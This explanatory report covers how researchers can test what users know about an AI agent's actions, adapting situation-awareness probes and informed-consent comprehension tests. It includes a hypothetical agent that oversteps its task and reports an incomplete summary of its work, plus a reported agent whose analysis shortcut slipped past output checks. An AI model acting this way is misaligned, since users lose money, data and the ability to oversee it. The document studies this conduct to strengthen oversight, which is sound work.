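# Testing what users know about their AI agent's actions and powers

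## What a user can know about an agent's work

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools such as a browser, files or email to carry out a task over many steps. The person an agent acts for is its principal. In everyday use, the principal is nearly always also the user, who types the request, does something else while the agent works, and is affected by the outcome.

Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that users of agents delegate discretion along with action. A navigation app only finds a route, but an agent receives a goal and works out how to reach it, making many choices that the request left open. The user may never learn of these choices. Researchers can test whether the user knows about them much as they test what pilots or patients know, by asking questions and checking the answers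 against a record. Before they can do so, someone has to establish what there is to know.

### The hotel and the inbox

Suppose that a user asks an agent to book a hotel for a conference and to clear the newsletters out of an inbox, then leaves for a meeting. On returning, the user finds a short message: hotel booked, inbox clean. Behind that message lies a log of 140 steps. Most of them are searches, page loads and clicks that nobody would care to hear about. Along the way, however, the agent did six things that matter:

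1. It made a non-refundable booking.
2. It saved the user's payment card on the hotel's site.
3. It sent an email accepting a dinner invitation.
4. It unsubscribed the user from 23 mailing lists.
5. It moved 410 messages to the trash, two of them receipts.
6. It gave a booking site access to the user's calendar.

These are material actions, meaning actions the user would want to know about because they cost money, disclose data, bind the user or are hard to undo. Whoever writes the answer key has to judge which actions qualify. Few of the six are ordinary malfunctions. For example, the user never said that the room had to be refundable. The dinner is harder to excuse because nobody asked for it. Only the receipts are plainly an error, and they are a silent defect, one that produces no visible failure. The user finds out when an expense claim falls due, if at all. *What Did the Agent Actually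 Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark that scores monitors on whether they can find consequential choices that never surfaced to the user during a long run.

### Three levels of awareness

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, situation awareness means knowing what is going on. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives Mica Endsley's standard definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of a situation within some stretch of time and space. Level 2 is comprehending what they mean. Level 3 is projecting their state in the near future.

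At Level 1, the user in the hotel case knows that the agent booked a certain room at a certain rate and moved 410 messages to the trash. At Level 2, the user knows that the rate makes the trip expensive to cancel and that the trash now holds two receipts an employer will ask for. At Level 3, the user can foresee that the mail service may empty the trash in a few weeks and delete the receipts, that a dinner host will keep a seat free, and that the booking site will be able to read the calendar until somebody revokes the permission.

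Even highly trained people can reach one level and miss the next. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. Slides by SA Technologies, the consultancy that Endsley founded, list the accident as a possible error of mode awareness. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If that is what happened, they could see the setting but misunderstood it. A user who reads "calendar connected" in a log and thinks it is just a convenience of the booking form makes the same kind of mistake, with much lower stakes.

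### Four objects of knowledge

The levels describe how well a user understands something. They leave open what that something is, and with an agent there are four candidates.

| Object of knowledge | A question from the hotel case | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has done | Did it delete anything besides newsletters? | Yes, it moved two receipts to the trash |
| What it is doing | (Asked mid-run) What is it working on now? | Paying for the room |
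| What it will do next | (Asked mid-run) What comes after the payment? | Sorting the inbox |
| What it is able to do | Can it send email without asking first? | Yes |

The National Academies' report proposes a similar list for research on awareness of AI systems, including the system's status, its goals, the state of its tasks, its ability to perform them and its projected actions. The list covers the present, the future and ability, but has no separate entry for the past. The committee was thinking of military operations and perhaps did not need one. A pilot who knows the plane's current altitude, heading and fuel can mostly do without knowing how they came about. An agent's past actions, however, leave traces in separate places, such as a hotel's server, a stranger's inbox and a trash folder, so no single display of the present shows everything the agent has done.

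The four objects also differ in how an answer can be checked. A complete log shows what the agent has done. An answer about what the agent is doing can be right only for the moment when the question is asked. What it will do next may not be settled yet, because agents revise their plans when they run into errors, so a questioner has to wait to check the answer. What it is able to do depends partly on its permissions, which a settings page can list, and partly on its competence, which only trials can show.

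Confusing an agent's plan with its actions leads to confident mistakes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that, when they reviewed an agent's work, they relied heavily on its plan as a faithful proxy for what it had done. But a plan is at best a forecast. In the hotel case, the plan might have been to find a room near the venue, book it, unsubscribe from the newsletters and delete the old ones. A user who knew every step of that plan would still not know about the saved card, the dinner or the calendar.

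Finished actions can also change what is possible later. The hotel's site now has the user's card saved, so a later run might pay there without anyone typing the number. The booking site can still read the calendar, even though the agent stopped work long ago. A user who missed these two actions is therefore also wrong about what the agent and the booking site can do now.

### Awareness and the things people mistake for it

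If the run had gone flawlessly, with a refundable room, nothing but newsletters in the trash and no dinner, a user who never looked would still have known only that the job was finished. Knowing so little would not have mattered for that one run. But the user could not have told it from the run with six material actions, because both end in the same short message.

Checking the result is not enough to close this gap. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents on routine analyses. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. Instead, the agent used a single fly's track to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly was close to the group average, so the output fell within tolerance and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only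 when they reviewed how the agent had reached its figures.

A user can also read all 140 steps and still miss what mattered. This user can name the hotels that the agent compared, and in what order, but overlooked the calendar permission because that line looked like the lines around it. If the log records only that 410 messages moved, without their subject lines, the user could not have found the receipts by reading it. The user has plenty of Level 1 knowledge, but most of it is about the wrong elements.

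Even when an interface is transparent, in the sense that it displays everything an agent does, users must attend to the display to become aware of what the agent did. Passi and Singh discuss a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce two city names. The raw log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace.

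Trusting an agent is different from knowing what it is doing. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about what they do while an agent runs. One of them, who could not evaluate the agent's work, said both "I don't know what it's doing" and "I basically trust it". These remarks are consistent, because trust is a willingness to rely on something, and people may well fall back on it precisely because they can't check. But the National Academies' committee notes that the level of trust directly affects how people allocate their attention, and through that their awareness.

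User satisfaction is also a poor measure of what users know. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on chatbots and concludes that interactions people find helpful or satisfying can still weaken the scepticism and self-monitoring that oversight needs. Because it is a position paper and its evidence comes from chatbots, it supports a warning about satisfaction ratings but gives little indication of how large the effect is in agents. The warning still fits the hotel case, where the user comes back to a booked room and an empty inbox and has every reason to be pleased.

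Mental workload can rise whether or not a user becomes more aware of what an agent is doing. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel that draws attention to decisions an agent is making while it runs, and had 16 people do tasks with and without it. With the panel, participants felt more involved in what the agent was doing, and some noticed decisions they had never specified. They also reported more mental workload. Part of the extra effort went into thinking about the task, which they welcomed, and part into working out how the panel's suggestions related to the main conversation. A workload score doesn't separate these two kinds of effort. A user could also truthfully report feeling more involved while getting the facts of the run wrong.

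### The out-of-the-loop problem

Automation can lower awareness even in professionals whose whole job is to stay aware. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account, written mostly about process plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working. Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes both jobs harder.

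Watching is the first method of checking to fail. Vigilance studies showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, if a computer applies more criteria than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that operators see the trend only once it is beyond control.

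Taking over fails because the operator's picture of the plant is out of date. A person who controls a process by hand builds this picture over time from earlier predictions and decisions. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act suddenly after hours of watching has not had this preparation.

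In an experiment reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice or make decisions, and then let it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness operators lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris judged that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since people take in less when they receive a decision than when they have to make it. Lost skill, complacency and poorer feedback are also possible causes of the wider out-of-the-loop problem.

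The passive-processing explanation also fits the hotel example. Someone who books a room by hand sees the word "non-refundable" while deciding whether to click, and so learns the condition without extra effort. Developers gave Dhanorkar and colleagues similar accounts. One described their understanding of code that an agent had written as "very surface level" and said that even changing a font size took quite some time.

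### From the cockpit to the software agent

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument directly to AI agents. The parallel is useful, but an agent's supervisor is in a different situation from a pilot, starting with physical location.

Unlike a pilot, an agent's user is often somewhere else or looking at something else. Eleven of the 12 people whom Pu and colleagues interviewed switched to other work during a run, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Ten of the 12 also said that they often watch the agent, which seems to conflict with Dhanorkar and colleagues' finding that developers rarely monitor in real time. The type of work may explain the difference, since the developers had split their tasks into small pieces and planned to review the output afterwards. Watching didn't always keep users informed, because Pu and colleagues' participants mostly found the agents'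 traces illegible, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Both studies rely on self-reports from small samples of people in the technology industry, and users without that background probably follow less of what an agent does.

An agent's work is also open-ended. Bainbridge noted that a person monitoring a complex process must know what correct behaviour would look like. In a batch process, the variables have a set trajectory to follow, but nobody has defined one for clearing an inbox. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes agents that take many actions on a single instruction, across browsers, files, accounts, slide editors and calendars, in ways that users may not be able to oversee effectively. A flight crew can study an autopilot's modes before take-off, but an agent's user has usually had no training, and no manual could list every sequence of actions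 the agent might produce.

Bainbridge held that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Agents mostly break this rule. Their logs are longer than anyone will read to check a hotel booking. Pausing for permission at each step leads to what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which users who have seen enough prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

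An agent's user can have more time than a pilot to recover after losing track. A pilot may have seconds, while the user in the hotel case has between no time and several months, depending on the action. The non-refundable booking probably couldn't be reversed once the agent paid, but the user can restore the receipts until the trash empties and revoke the calendar permission at any time. What the user learns after the run is therefore still useful and worth testing. The aviation methods were designed to test knowledge during the task. SAGAT, the best known of them, pauses a simulation and questions the pilot on the spot, which requires someone to be at the controls.

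## Halting the task to ask questions: SAGAT and related probes

Mica Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) and first described it in a 1987 report for the aircraft maker Northrop. A researcher stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator what was going on at that moment. Researchers call such a question a freeze probe. It is closed-book, because the operator has to answer from memory. An open-book question lets people consult the screen or a log.

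### The procedure

Before asking questions, testers have to decide what an operator ought to know, usually through goal-directed task analysis. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) explain this method for people who test military equipment in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. Testers interview experts in the job, list the operator's goals, break each goal down into decisions, and work out what information each decision needs at each of Endsley's three levels.

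Their example is an air traffic controller whose goal is to keep aircraft apart. At Level 1, the controller needs to know which aircraft are in the airspace and where they are. At Level 2, the controller needs to understand where each one intends to go and how the weather affects it, and at Level 3, whether two courses will cross. These needs are easy to turn into questions, such as where a flight is now, which aircraft has bad weather on its route, and which two will come too close if neither turns. The analysis takes a lot of time, but without it a tester has no good basis for choosing what to ask.

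Endsley gave rules for the rest of the procedure in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Operators first practise, usually over three to five halts. The researcher tells them to do their job as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary. The first halt comes no sooner than three to five minutes into a trial, to give the operator time to build up a picture of the situation, and later halts are at least a minute apart. Within those limits the timing is random, because when researchers tied halts to particular events or fixed times, participants worked out the pattern and could prepare.

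At the halt, the simulator freezes and the displays go blank. The operator then answers questions drawn at random from the whole bank, covering all three levels of situation awareness. Operators who are unsure should guess, without penalty for wrong answers, because experienced people also rely on default assumptions when they make real decisions. After a set time the simulation resumes, whether or not the operator has finished.

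The researcher scores the answers against the state the simulator recorded at the freeze. An answer counts as right if it falls within a tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour either side of the true ground speed. If the computer has no answer to a question about comprehension or projection, an expert who has seen all the information supplies one, so the objective score can depend on the expert's judgement at these higher levels. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers to each question were enough for each design being compared, at least when the same people try all the designs.

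SAGAT questions mostly cover the present and the near future. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, writing in Garland and Endsley's volume, added questions about the past when they adapted the method for nuclear control rooms. Their inventory, SACRI, covers 35 plant parameters in three time frames, for a total of 105 questions. For example, operators say how the level in a vessel compares with the recent past, how it compares with normal, and how it will change over the next few minutes. In one scenario, Collier and Follesø halted the simulator 13 times and asked 12 questions at each halt. They checked the answers against time-stamped logs, much as a researcher could check a user's answers against an agent's log.

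### A question bank from 2025

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) published their whole question bank in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) They had 31 people fly a simulator that NASA designed for non-pilots. Participants do four jobs at once: watching dials and warning lights, taking over steering when the autopilot fails, retuning radios on instruction, and keeping two fuel tanks within limits by switching pumps on and off. Smith and colleagues added rules that connect the jobs, which gave participants something to understand and foresee as well as watch. For example, if both flight computers fail, the autopilot disengages.

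Each person flew for 24 minutes, and the task halted 12 times, at random intervals of one and a half to two and a half minutes. At each halt the display went blank and the computer drew 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, from a bank of 91. The 91 questions were made from 27 templates by changing the name of a pump, tank, radio or light.

| Level | Sample question | What a participant needs in order to answer |
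|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is pump 3 switched on? | The pump's current state |
| 1 | Is the tracking task in manual mode? | Whether the autopilot is still steering |
| 2 | Is the fuel level of tank A increasing? | The state of every pump that affects the tank, and their combined effect |
| 2 | Would turning on pump 2 help to correct a tank that is outside its limits? | Which tanks are out of limits, and where the pump sends fuel |
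| 3 | If nobody changes the pumps, will tank A break its lower limit within 30 seconds? | The tank's level, and how fast it is falling |
| 3 | Will the autopilot fail within 15 seconds? | The rules for failure, and which of their conditions already hold |

It is not always clear which level a question belongs to. One Level 2 question is whether a radio session will begin in the next 30 seconds. This seems to require projection, but a panel on the display lists when to expect messages.

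Participants averaged 4.87 right answers out of 6 per level, and guessing alone would yield about 3. Most scores therefore fell within a narrow range, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions probably gave a noisier measure than a mixture of formats would have. To reduce the noise, they adjusted for the difficulty of each question and averaged each score with its neighbours.

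Smith and colleagues also paid participants for every right answer and doubled the rate on some trials. This departs from Endsley's instruction to treat the questions as secondary, but they did it because they wanted a wide range of scores to predict. The same payment would spoil a study of what people notice on their own.

### Leaving the screen on, or asking for a rating

SAGAT measures what operators can report once the display has gone, on the assumption that awareness is held in their heads. But a controller who can't recall an aircraft's altitude may know exactly where to find it at a glance. Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which also counts knowing where to look as knowledge.

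In SPAM, the task keeps running and the display stays visible. In the procedure Green and colleagues describe, the operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when the work allows, and then answers. The researcher measures how long a correct answer takes. Accuracy alone would reveal little, because most people could eventually find many of the answers on the screen. An operator who already knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to look takes a little longer, and one who has lost track of the situation has to search. These real-time probes are based on the view that awareness is shared between the person and the display.

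SPAM mostly measures awareness in quiet moments, because operators wait for one before taking a question, but awareness may be poorest when they are busiest. A slow answer may also mean only that the operator was still working on the task.

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators finish a mission and then rate their own understanding, the demands on their attention and the attention they had to spare. These ratings are not checked against an answer key. SART is quick, doesn't interrupt the task and works for any job without a task analysis. But it assumes that people can tell how aware they are, and an operator who never noticed an aircraft has no reason to give a lower rating for missing it. Two of the three scales concern attention, and critics often object that SART largely measures mental workload.

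People's impressions of how well they are following their surroundings can differ from their answers when a task is halted. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) had 30 people work alongside a robot dog in a mock search-and-rescue task. Half saw guidance through augmented-reality glasses, which overlay graphics on the real room, and half saw the same information on a phone. The glasses group felt less strongly that the interface drew their attention away from their surroundings (3.6 against 4.33 on a five-point scale). But when the researchers halted the task and asked about those surroundings, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the nine questions. With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but its results do not support the glasses group's impression.

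### The evidence for each method

SAGAT has the longest record, and Endsley produced much of it. In her 1995 chapter she reported that SAGAT scores predicted how well pilots performed in a combat simulation, and that four people, a very small sample for a claim about reliability, scored consistently across two sets of trials. Collier and Follesø had somewhat more varied evidence for SACRI. A licensed crew from a Finnish nuclear plant scored significantly higher than unlicensed research staff, as one would expect from a test of knowledge about the plant.

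Endsley has since published a meta-analysis of 243 studies that compares SAGAT with SPAM. According to Green and colleagues, it indicates that both methods are reliable and predict performance about equally well. Green and colleagues also report that Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a separate meta-analysis in 2022. This outside agreement is especially useful because Endsley was assessing her own method. On this evidence, researchers can choose between the two methods based on the kind of knowledge they want to study.

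Self-ratings such as SART do worse than probes such as SAGAT. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis suggests that SART scores do not predict how well people answer questions with known answers. Bakdash and colleagues found that SART only weakly predicts mission performance.

The broadest survey is *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which Moens and colleagues published in *Human Factors*. They combined 14 systematic reviews, covering more than 477 separate studies, and counted 38 tools for measuring awareness. They sorted the tools into self-ratings, observer ratings, probes and physiological measures, and found little evidence of quality for most of them. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, along with concerns about its usability. They suggest it as current best practice but recommend other tools for particular contexts. Some of SAGAT's lead may reflect how often people have studied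 it, so a newer tool with less evidence could be just as good.

### Does halting disturb the task?

The oldest worry about SAGAT is that people may behave differently after an interruption or when they expect one. In one of her 1995 experiments, Endsley halted 15-minute trials up to three times, for up to two minutes at a time, and found no effect on pilots' performance.

That left open the possibility that merely expecting a halt changes how people work. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who flew a simulated sweep against four enemy aircraft. Each pilot flew five trials knowing there would be no halt, five after a warning of a possible halt that never came, and five after the same warning in which she did halt the simulation, for two minutes. Over the 90 trials, the number of enemy aircraft shot down was almost identical in the three conditions (p = 0.861). The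 pilots lost their own aircraft slightly more often when they expected a halt that did not come, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.223). Afterwards they said the warning had made no difference to them.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the study had only six pilots. The analysis also treated the 90 trials as separate observations, although each pilot flew 15 of them. Differences between pilots therefore added to the unexplained variation, making a small effect of halting harder to detect. Kills and losses are also coarse measures. A pilot might start checking the fuel gauge more often in case a question about fuel came up, and still shoot down as many aircraft.

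A SPAM question also disrupts the operator, because it arrives while the task is running and competes for attention. Halting the task may be impossible outside a simulator. Endsley suggested that a tester could question one pilot aloud in flight while another takes the controls, but urged extreme caution. Green and colleagues, who test equipment under realistic field conditions, advise running separate short exercises that can be stopped for questions.

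### Does a blank screen test memory instead of awareness?

In another of the 1995 experiments, Endsley found that pilots could still report what they knew five or six minutes after the displays went blank. This counters the objection that people forget while they work through the questions. It doesn't show whether people with better memories score higher from the start, regardless of how well they follow the task.

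Gonzalez and Wimisberg (2007), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making*, tested this by blanking the display during questions for 17 participants and leaving it visible for the other 19. All 36 ran a simulated water plant with 23 tanks, opening and closing pumps to move water out before a series of deadlines, with no more than five pumps running at once. Each person played 18 trials over three days, and each trial stopped twice, at random moments, for two minutes of questions. The group with the visible display could look up answers, but this was not quite SPAM because the simulation was still halted.

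People who could see the display answered 57% of questions correctly, against 39% for people who could not. The gap was widest on perception questions, such as which pumps were active, where the scores were 75% and 42%. The scores were 43% and 33% on comprehension questions, and 46% and 44% on projection questions, such as how much water the participant would fail to move by the deadline.

These figures support both sides of the argument. Blanking the screen clearly makes perception questions harder, and some of the people who missed them could have read the answer off the display. But keeping the screen visible barely helped people predict what would happen next, and even then they missed a quarter of the perception questions and more than half of the others.

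Gonzalez and Wimisberg also gave everyone a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. When they analysed the two groups separately, memory predicted awareness scores only in the group with the covered display. They took this to confirm that SAGAT draws on working memory, but when they analysed both groups together, memory did not matter significantly more with the display covered, which weakens the evidence a little. The link between memory and scores weakened over the 18 trials, which suggests that people depend less on memory when they know a task well. Most users of agents have no comparable practice, since each run is different, so their closed-book scores may reflect memory more than an experienced pilot's would.

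### Do the questions tell people what to watch?

Someone who has just been asked how much fuel is left will probably look at the fuel gauge when the simulation resumes. Endsley's solution is to draw questions at random from a broad bank. If any part of the situation might come up, attending to one part at the expense of another won't raise the total score. For the same reason, she advised against asking only about the features a researcher cares about. People might seem more aware of a new display only because they are paying less attention to something else.

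Drawing questions at random from a bank removes the advantage of guessing which one comes next, but participants can still learn from the questions as a whole what the researcher considers important. Gonzalez and Wimisberg concede that their questions may have drawn participants' attention to the right parts of the display. They questioned every participant, so they had no unquestioned group for comparison.

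Both groups answered the same questions, but only people with the covered display improved with practice. If the questions had simply taught people which features mattered, one might expect the other group to have improved too, since it had plenty of room to. But people who can look up the answer have little reason to prepare for the question, so the results fit either explanation.

How much cueing matters depends on how the researcher will use the scores. If two groups use different displays but answer the same questions, both get the same hints, so comparing their scores is still informative. Cueing is a bigger problem for claims about how much people know in ordinary use, because people normally aren't asked these questions.

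### Estimating awareness from the body

Smith and colleagues wanted to measure awareness without interrupting participants. Participants wore sensors that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG), blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The researchers then built statistical models that used these recordings to predict participants' scores on the freeze probes.

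Smith and colleagues tested their models on data not used to build them and reported how much of the variation in scores the models could predict, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Their best model for the total score reached 0.48 and needed only EEG and eye tracking. A model that combined all six sensors reached 0.21 for perception, 0.29 for comprehension and 0.34 for projection. Models trained on shuffled scores all did worse, so the signals carry some information about the scores. The researchers doubt that it is enough yet for use in live operations.

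The figures may also overstate how well the models perform. Every participant contributed to both the training data and the test data, so the study doesn't show that a model would work for a new person. Each score is also averaged with its neighbours, so some test scores are partly based on the same answers as training scores.

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Mica Endsley, used the same NASA task in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after they controlled for workload, difficulty and performance, but blood oxygen in the brain did not correlate with the scores. People scored about half as high on SAGAT when they only monitored the automation as when they did the work themselves. An agent's user is usually monitoring too, or is even less involved.

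Both teams still needed freeze probes because they were trying to predict SAGAT-style scores. Such a model outputs only a level of awareness, so it might suggest that a user has lost track, but it can't show whether the user knows that an agent saved a payment card.

### Halting an agent's run

Qu and colleagues' robot study shows how much of SAGAT can carry over when participants must keep track of another actor. They halted the task three times, each time pausing the robot and turning the participant's display white. At each halt they asked three questions about the room and three about the robot, including which way it was moving and which part of the room it would go to next. They could score the last question because a researcher was steering the robot along a planned route. People with the glasses were better than people with the phone at saying where the robot was in relation to them.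 At the first halt, 13 of 15 answered correctly with the glasses, compared with 7 of 15 with the phone. People with the glasses were no better at understanding what the robot was doing or predicting where it would go.

A researcher can do the same with a software agent by recording a run in advance and playing it back with halts, so that the next step is already known. In 1993 a team did this with videotapes of a nuclear control room. Endsley thought the approach might yield useful data but cautioned that nobody knew how the awareness of people who only watch compares with that of people doing the job. Watching is at least closer to the real role of an agent's user than to that of a control room operator. But laboratory participants will watch the run, while many users at home or in the office will be doing something else.

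In a simulator, halting the task also stops the operator. When the user of an agent is away, the researcher can do either one separately, pausing the agent without the user noticing or questioning the user while the agent carries on. Pausing the agent doesn't stop outside events. A hotel room may sell out, a website may log the agent out, and new email will keep arriving. A researcher who needs everything to stop has to use simulated websites and a simulated inbox. Otherwise it is simpler to let the agent work, note the exact time of the question, and score the answer against the log for that moment.

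Suppose the researcher does reach the user from the hotel example 35 minutes into an hour-long run and asks what the agent is doing. The user is in a meeting and has no idea. SAGAT samples moments at random because a pilot may have to act at any of them, but the user in the meeting doesn't have to act. The user's knowledge matters when there is something to decide: when the agent asks for permission, when the user returns and either accepts or checks the work, and when the user relies on it later, for instance by filing the expense claim that needs the deleted receipts.

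If questions follow every run, users will read the log to prepare, as Endsley found that people prepare for questions they can predict. Testers can avoid this by randomising which runs end in questions, rather than the minute at which questions come, and by telling users only that questions may come. Endsley similarly warned her pilots about halts but halted only half of the trials.

Hiding the display also needs a different arrangement, because blanking a screen has no effect when nobody is looking at it. The researcher has to withhold the agent's closing message instead. Questions asked before the user reads the message show what the user knew or assumed without it, and questions asked afterwards, with the message hidden again, show what it conveyed. If the user may search the log while being timed, as in SPAM, the researcher learns whether the facts can be found and how long it takes.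 Different people should answer under each condition, because anyone who has already heard the questions will know what to look for.

The task analysis matters more here than it did in the cockpit, and it has to draw on a different source. Expert controllers can tell a tester what any controller needs to know, but only the user knows whether a refundable rate mattered. Testers therefore need to ask the user rather than draw questions at random from the log. If each of the six material actions takes up one of the hotel log's 140 steps, 18 questions about randomly chosen steps would cover, on average, fewer than one of those actions.

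Collecting data will also be slow. Smith and colleagues got 12 sets of answers from each person in 24 minutes, but an hour-long run with one good moment for questions yields only one set. Getting Endsley's 30 to 60 answers per question therefore takes at least 30 to 60 runs for each design, and several times more if each user answers only some of the questions.

In a simulator, the last step is to resume the task. Gonzalez and Wimisberg never told their participants which answers were right, and this harmed no one. But when the inbox and calendar are real, a user who isn't told the right answers may not know to revoke a booking site's access or recover receipts from the trash. The researcher therefore has to give the user the right answers at the end, and can no longer treat them as an ordinary user in the study after that.

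## Comprehension tests in research on informed consent

A patient who misunderstands a drug trial may agree to something they would otherwise refuse, so the doctor recruiting them has to correct their mistakes, which Gonzalez and Wimisberg didn't have to do with a simulated water plant. Medical researchers have therefore developed tests of informed consent, meaning permission based on an understanding of what a procedure involves.

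### What a signature shows

The principle of informed consent in research goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, list five conditions for it. The person must be free from coercion, be capable of deciding, receive the relevant information, understand it, and make a decision. Researchers normally collect a signature before anyone joins a trial, and it is good evidence of a decision but weak evidence of the other four conditions.

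*Understood Consent Versus Informed Consent*, a paper on research with children, points out that a signed consent form doesn't show how the researcher obtained it. It cites a survey in which one in seven recent trial participants said that nobody from the research team had gone through the form with them.

Research staff often fail to find out what participants have understood. In a survey reported in *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirm a participant's understanding, but most did so by asking whether the person had any questions. Someone who has missed an important fact may not know there is anything to ask about. Staff may also overstate how often they confirm understanding. In an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, nobody confirmed the participant's understanding in almost 83% of cases.

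A misunderstanding can matter even if the trial goes well. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007) argue in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* that people who benefit from a trial may still have been wronged if they lacked information essential to their decision.

### Recall, understanding and appreciation

Consent researchers distinguish several abilities that are easy to mix up in a single question. Recall is retrieving a fact from memory. Understanding is grasping what the fact means, which people can show by putting it in their own words. Appreciation is seeing that the fact applies to oneself.

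Suppose a trial assigns half its participants to a drug and half to a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. A patient who remembers the word "randomised" has recalled the term, and one who explains that chance decides who gets the drug has understood it. If the second patient adds "so I may be taking a dummy pill for six months", they also appreciate how it applies to them.

People can recite a phrase without ever understanding it, or understand a fact when they sign a consent form and later forget it. A closed-book test given weeks later can't distinguish forgetting from never having understood.

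### Questionnaires and interviews

Researchers have built many instruments for testing consent, and three of them show the main choices of format. The systematic review *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials* describes the first two in the table, and *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* describes the third.

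| | QuIC | UBACC | MacCAT-CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire | University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent | MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research |
| Format | The participant fills in a form | A researcher asks the questions aloud | A trained interviewer asks questions and follows up |
| Length | 20 factual items and 14 self-ratings, about 7 minutes | 10 items, under 5 minutes | 21 items, about 20 minutes |
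| Typical item | My treatment has been proven to be the best for my cancer (agree, unsure or disagree) | Do you have to be in this study if you do not want to participate? | What is the purpose of this study? |
| Scoring | Separate scores for knowledge and self-rated understanding, each from 0 to 100 | 0, 1 or 2 points per item, 20 in total | 0, 1 or 2 points per answer, with separate scores for each ability |

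Steven Joffe and colleagues designed the QuIC for cancer trials and published it in 2001. It gives one score for what people know and another for what they think they know. In Boston, 207 cancer patients filled it in about two weeks after agreeing to join a trial. Their average knowledge score was 77.8, their median rating of their own understanding was 89.3, and 90% were satisfied with the consent process. The two scores correlated only weakly (0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match), so patients' confidence was a poor guide to their knowledge. Clinicians' ratings of each patient's understanding were about as poor a guide.

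The average score of 77.8 hides facts that most of these patients missed. About three-quarters did not recognise that their trial involved non-standard treatment, and 70% did not recognise that the treatment was unproven. Easy items raised the average, such as whether patients could have declined to take part, which almost all of them knew.

Dilip Jeste and colleagues introduced the UBACC in *A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research* (2007). They tested it on 127 outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 30 healthy people, all of whom received information about a simulated drug trial. The UBACC is a screening tool meant to identify people who need a fuller assessment or a better explanation before they enrol. Four of its items concern understanding, five appreciation and one reasoning. Before recruitment starts, the investigators write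 out which answers to each question will earn 0, 1 or 2 points, according to *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a trial protocol from Botswana.

The MacCAT-CR is more thorough, covering understanding, appreciation, reasoning with the information, and expressing a choice. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* describes a Spanish version with 13 questions on understanding alone, worth up to 26 points. The interviewer scores answers during the conversation so they can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague, which isn't possible with a questionnaire that people fill in by themselves.

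The interviewer also has to adapt the MacCAT-CR to each trial, which introduces a source of error that researchers have hardly examined. *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research*, a review of these instruments, reports that different interviewers usually agree when they score the same answers. But it found no data on whether two people preparing questions for the same trial would produce equivalent tests. If one person asks only about common side effects and the other asks about a rare but permanent one, the same patient could do well on one test and badly on the other.

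### Teach-back

Teach-back is a conversation in which people restate information in their own words. A surgeon might say, "I want to check that I explained this clearly. What will happen if we find an infection?" If the patient leaves something out or gets it wrong, the surgeon explains it again, usually in different words, and asks the patient to restate it.

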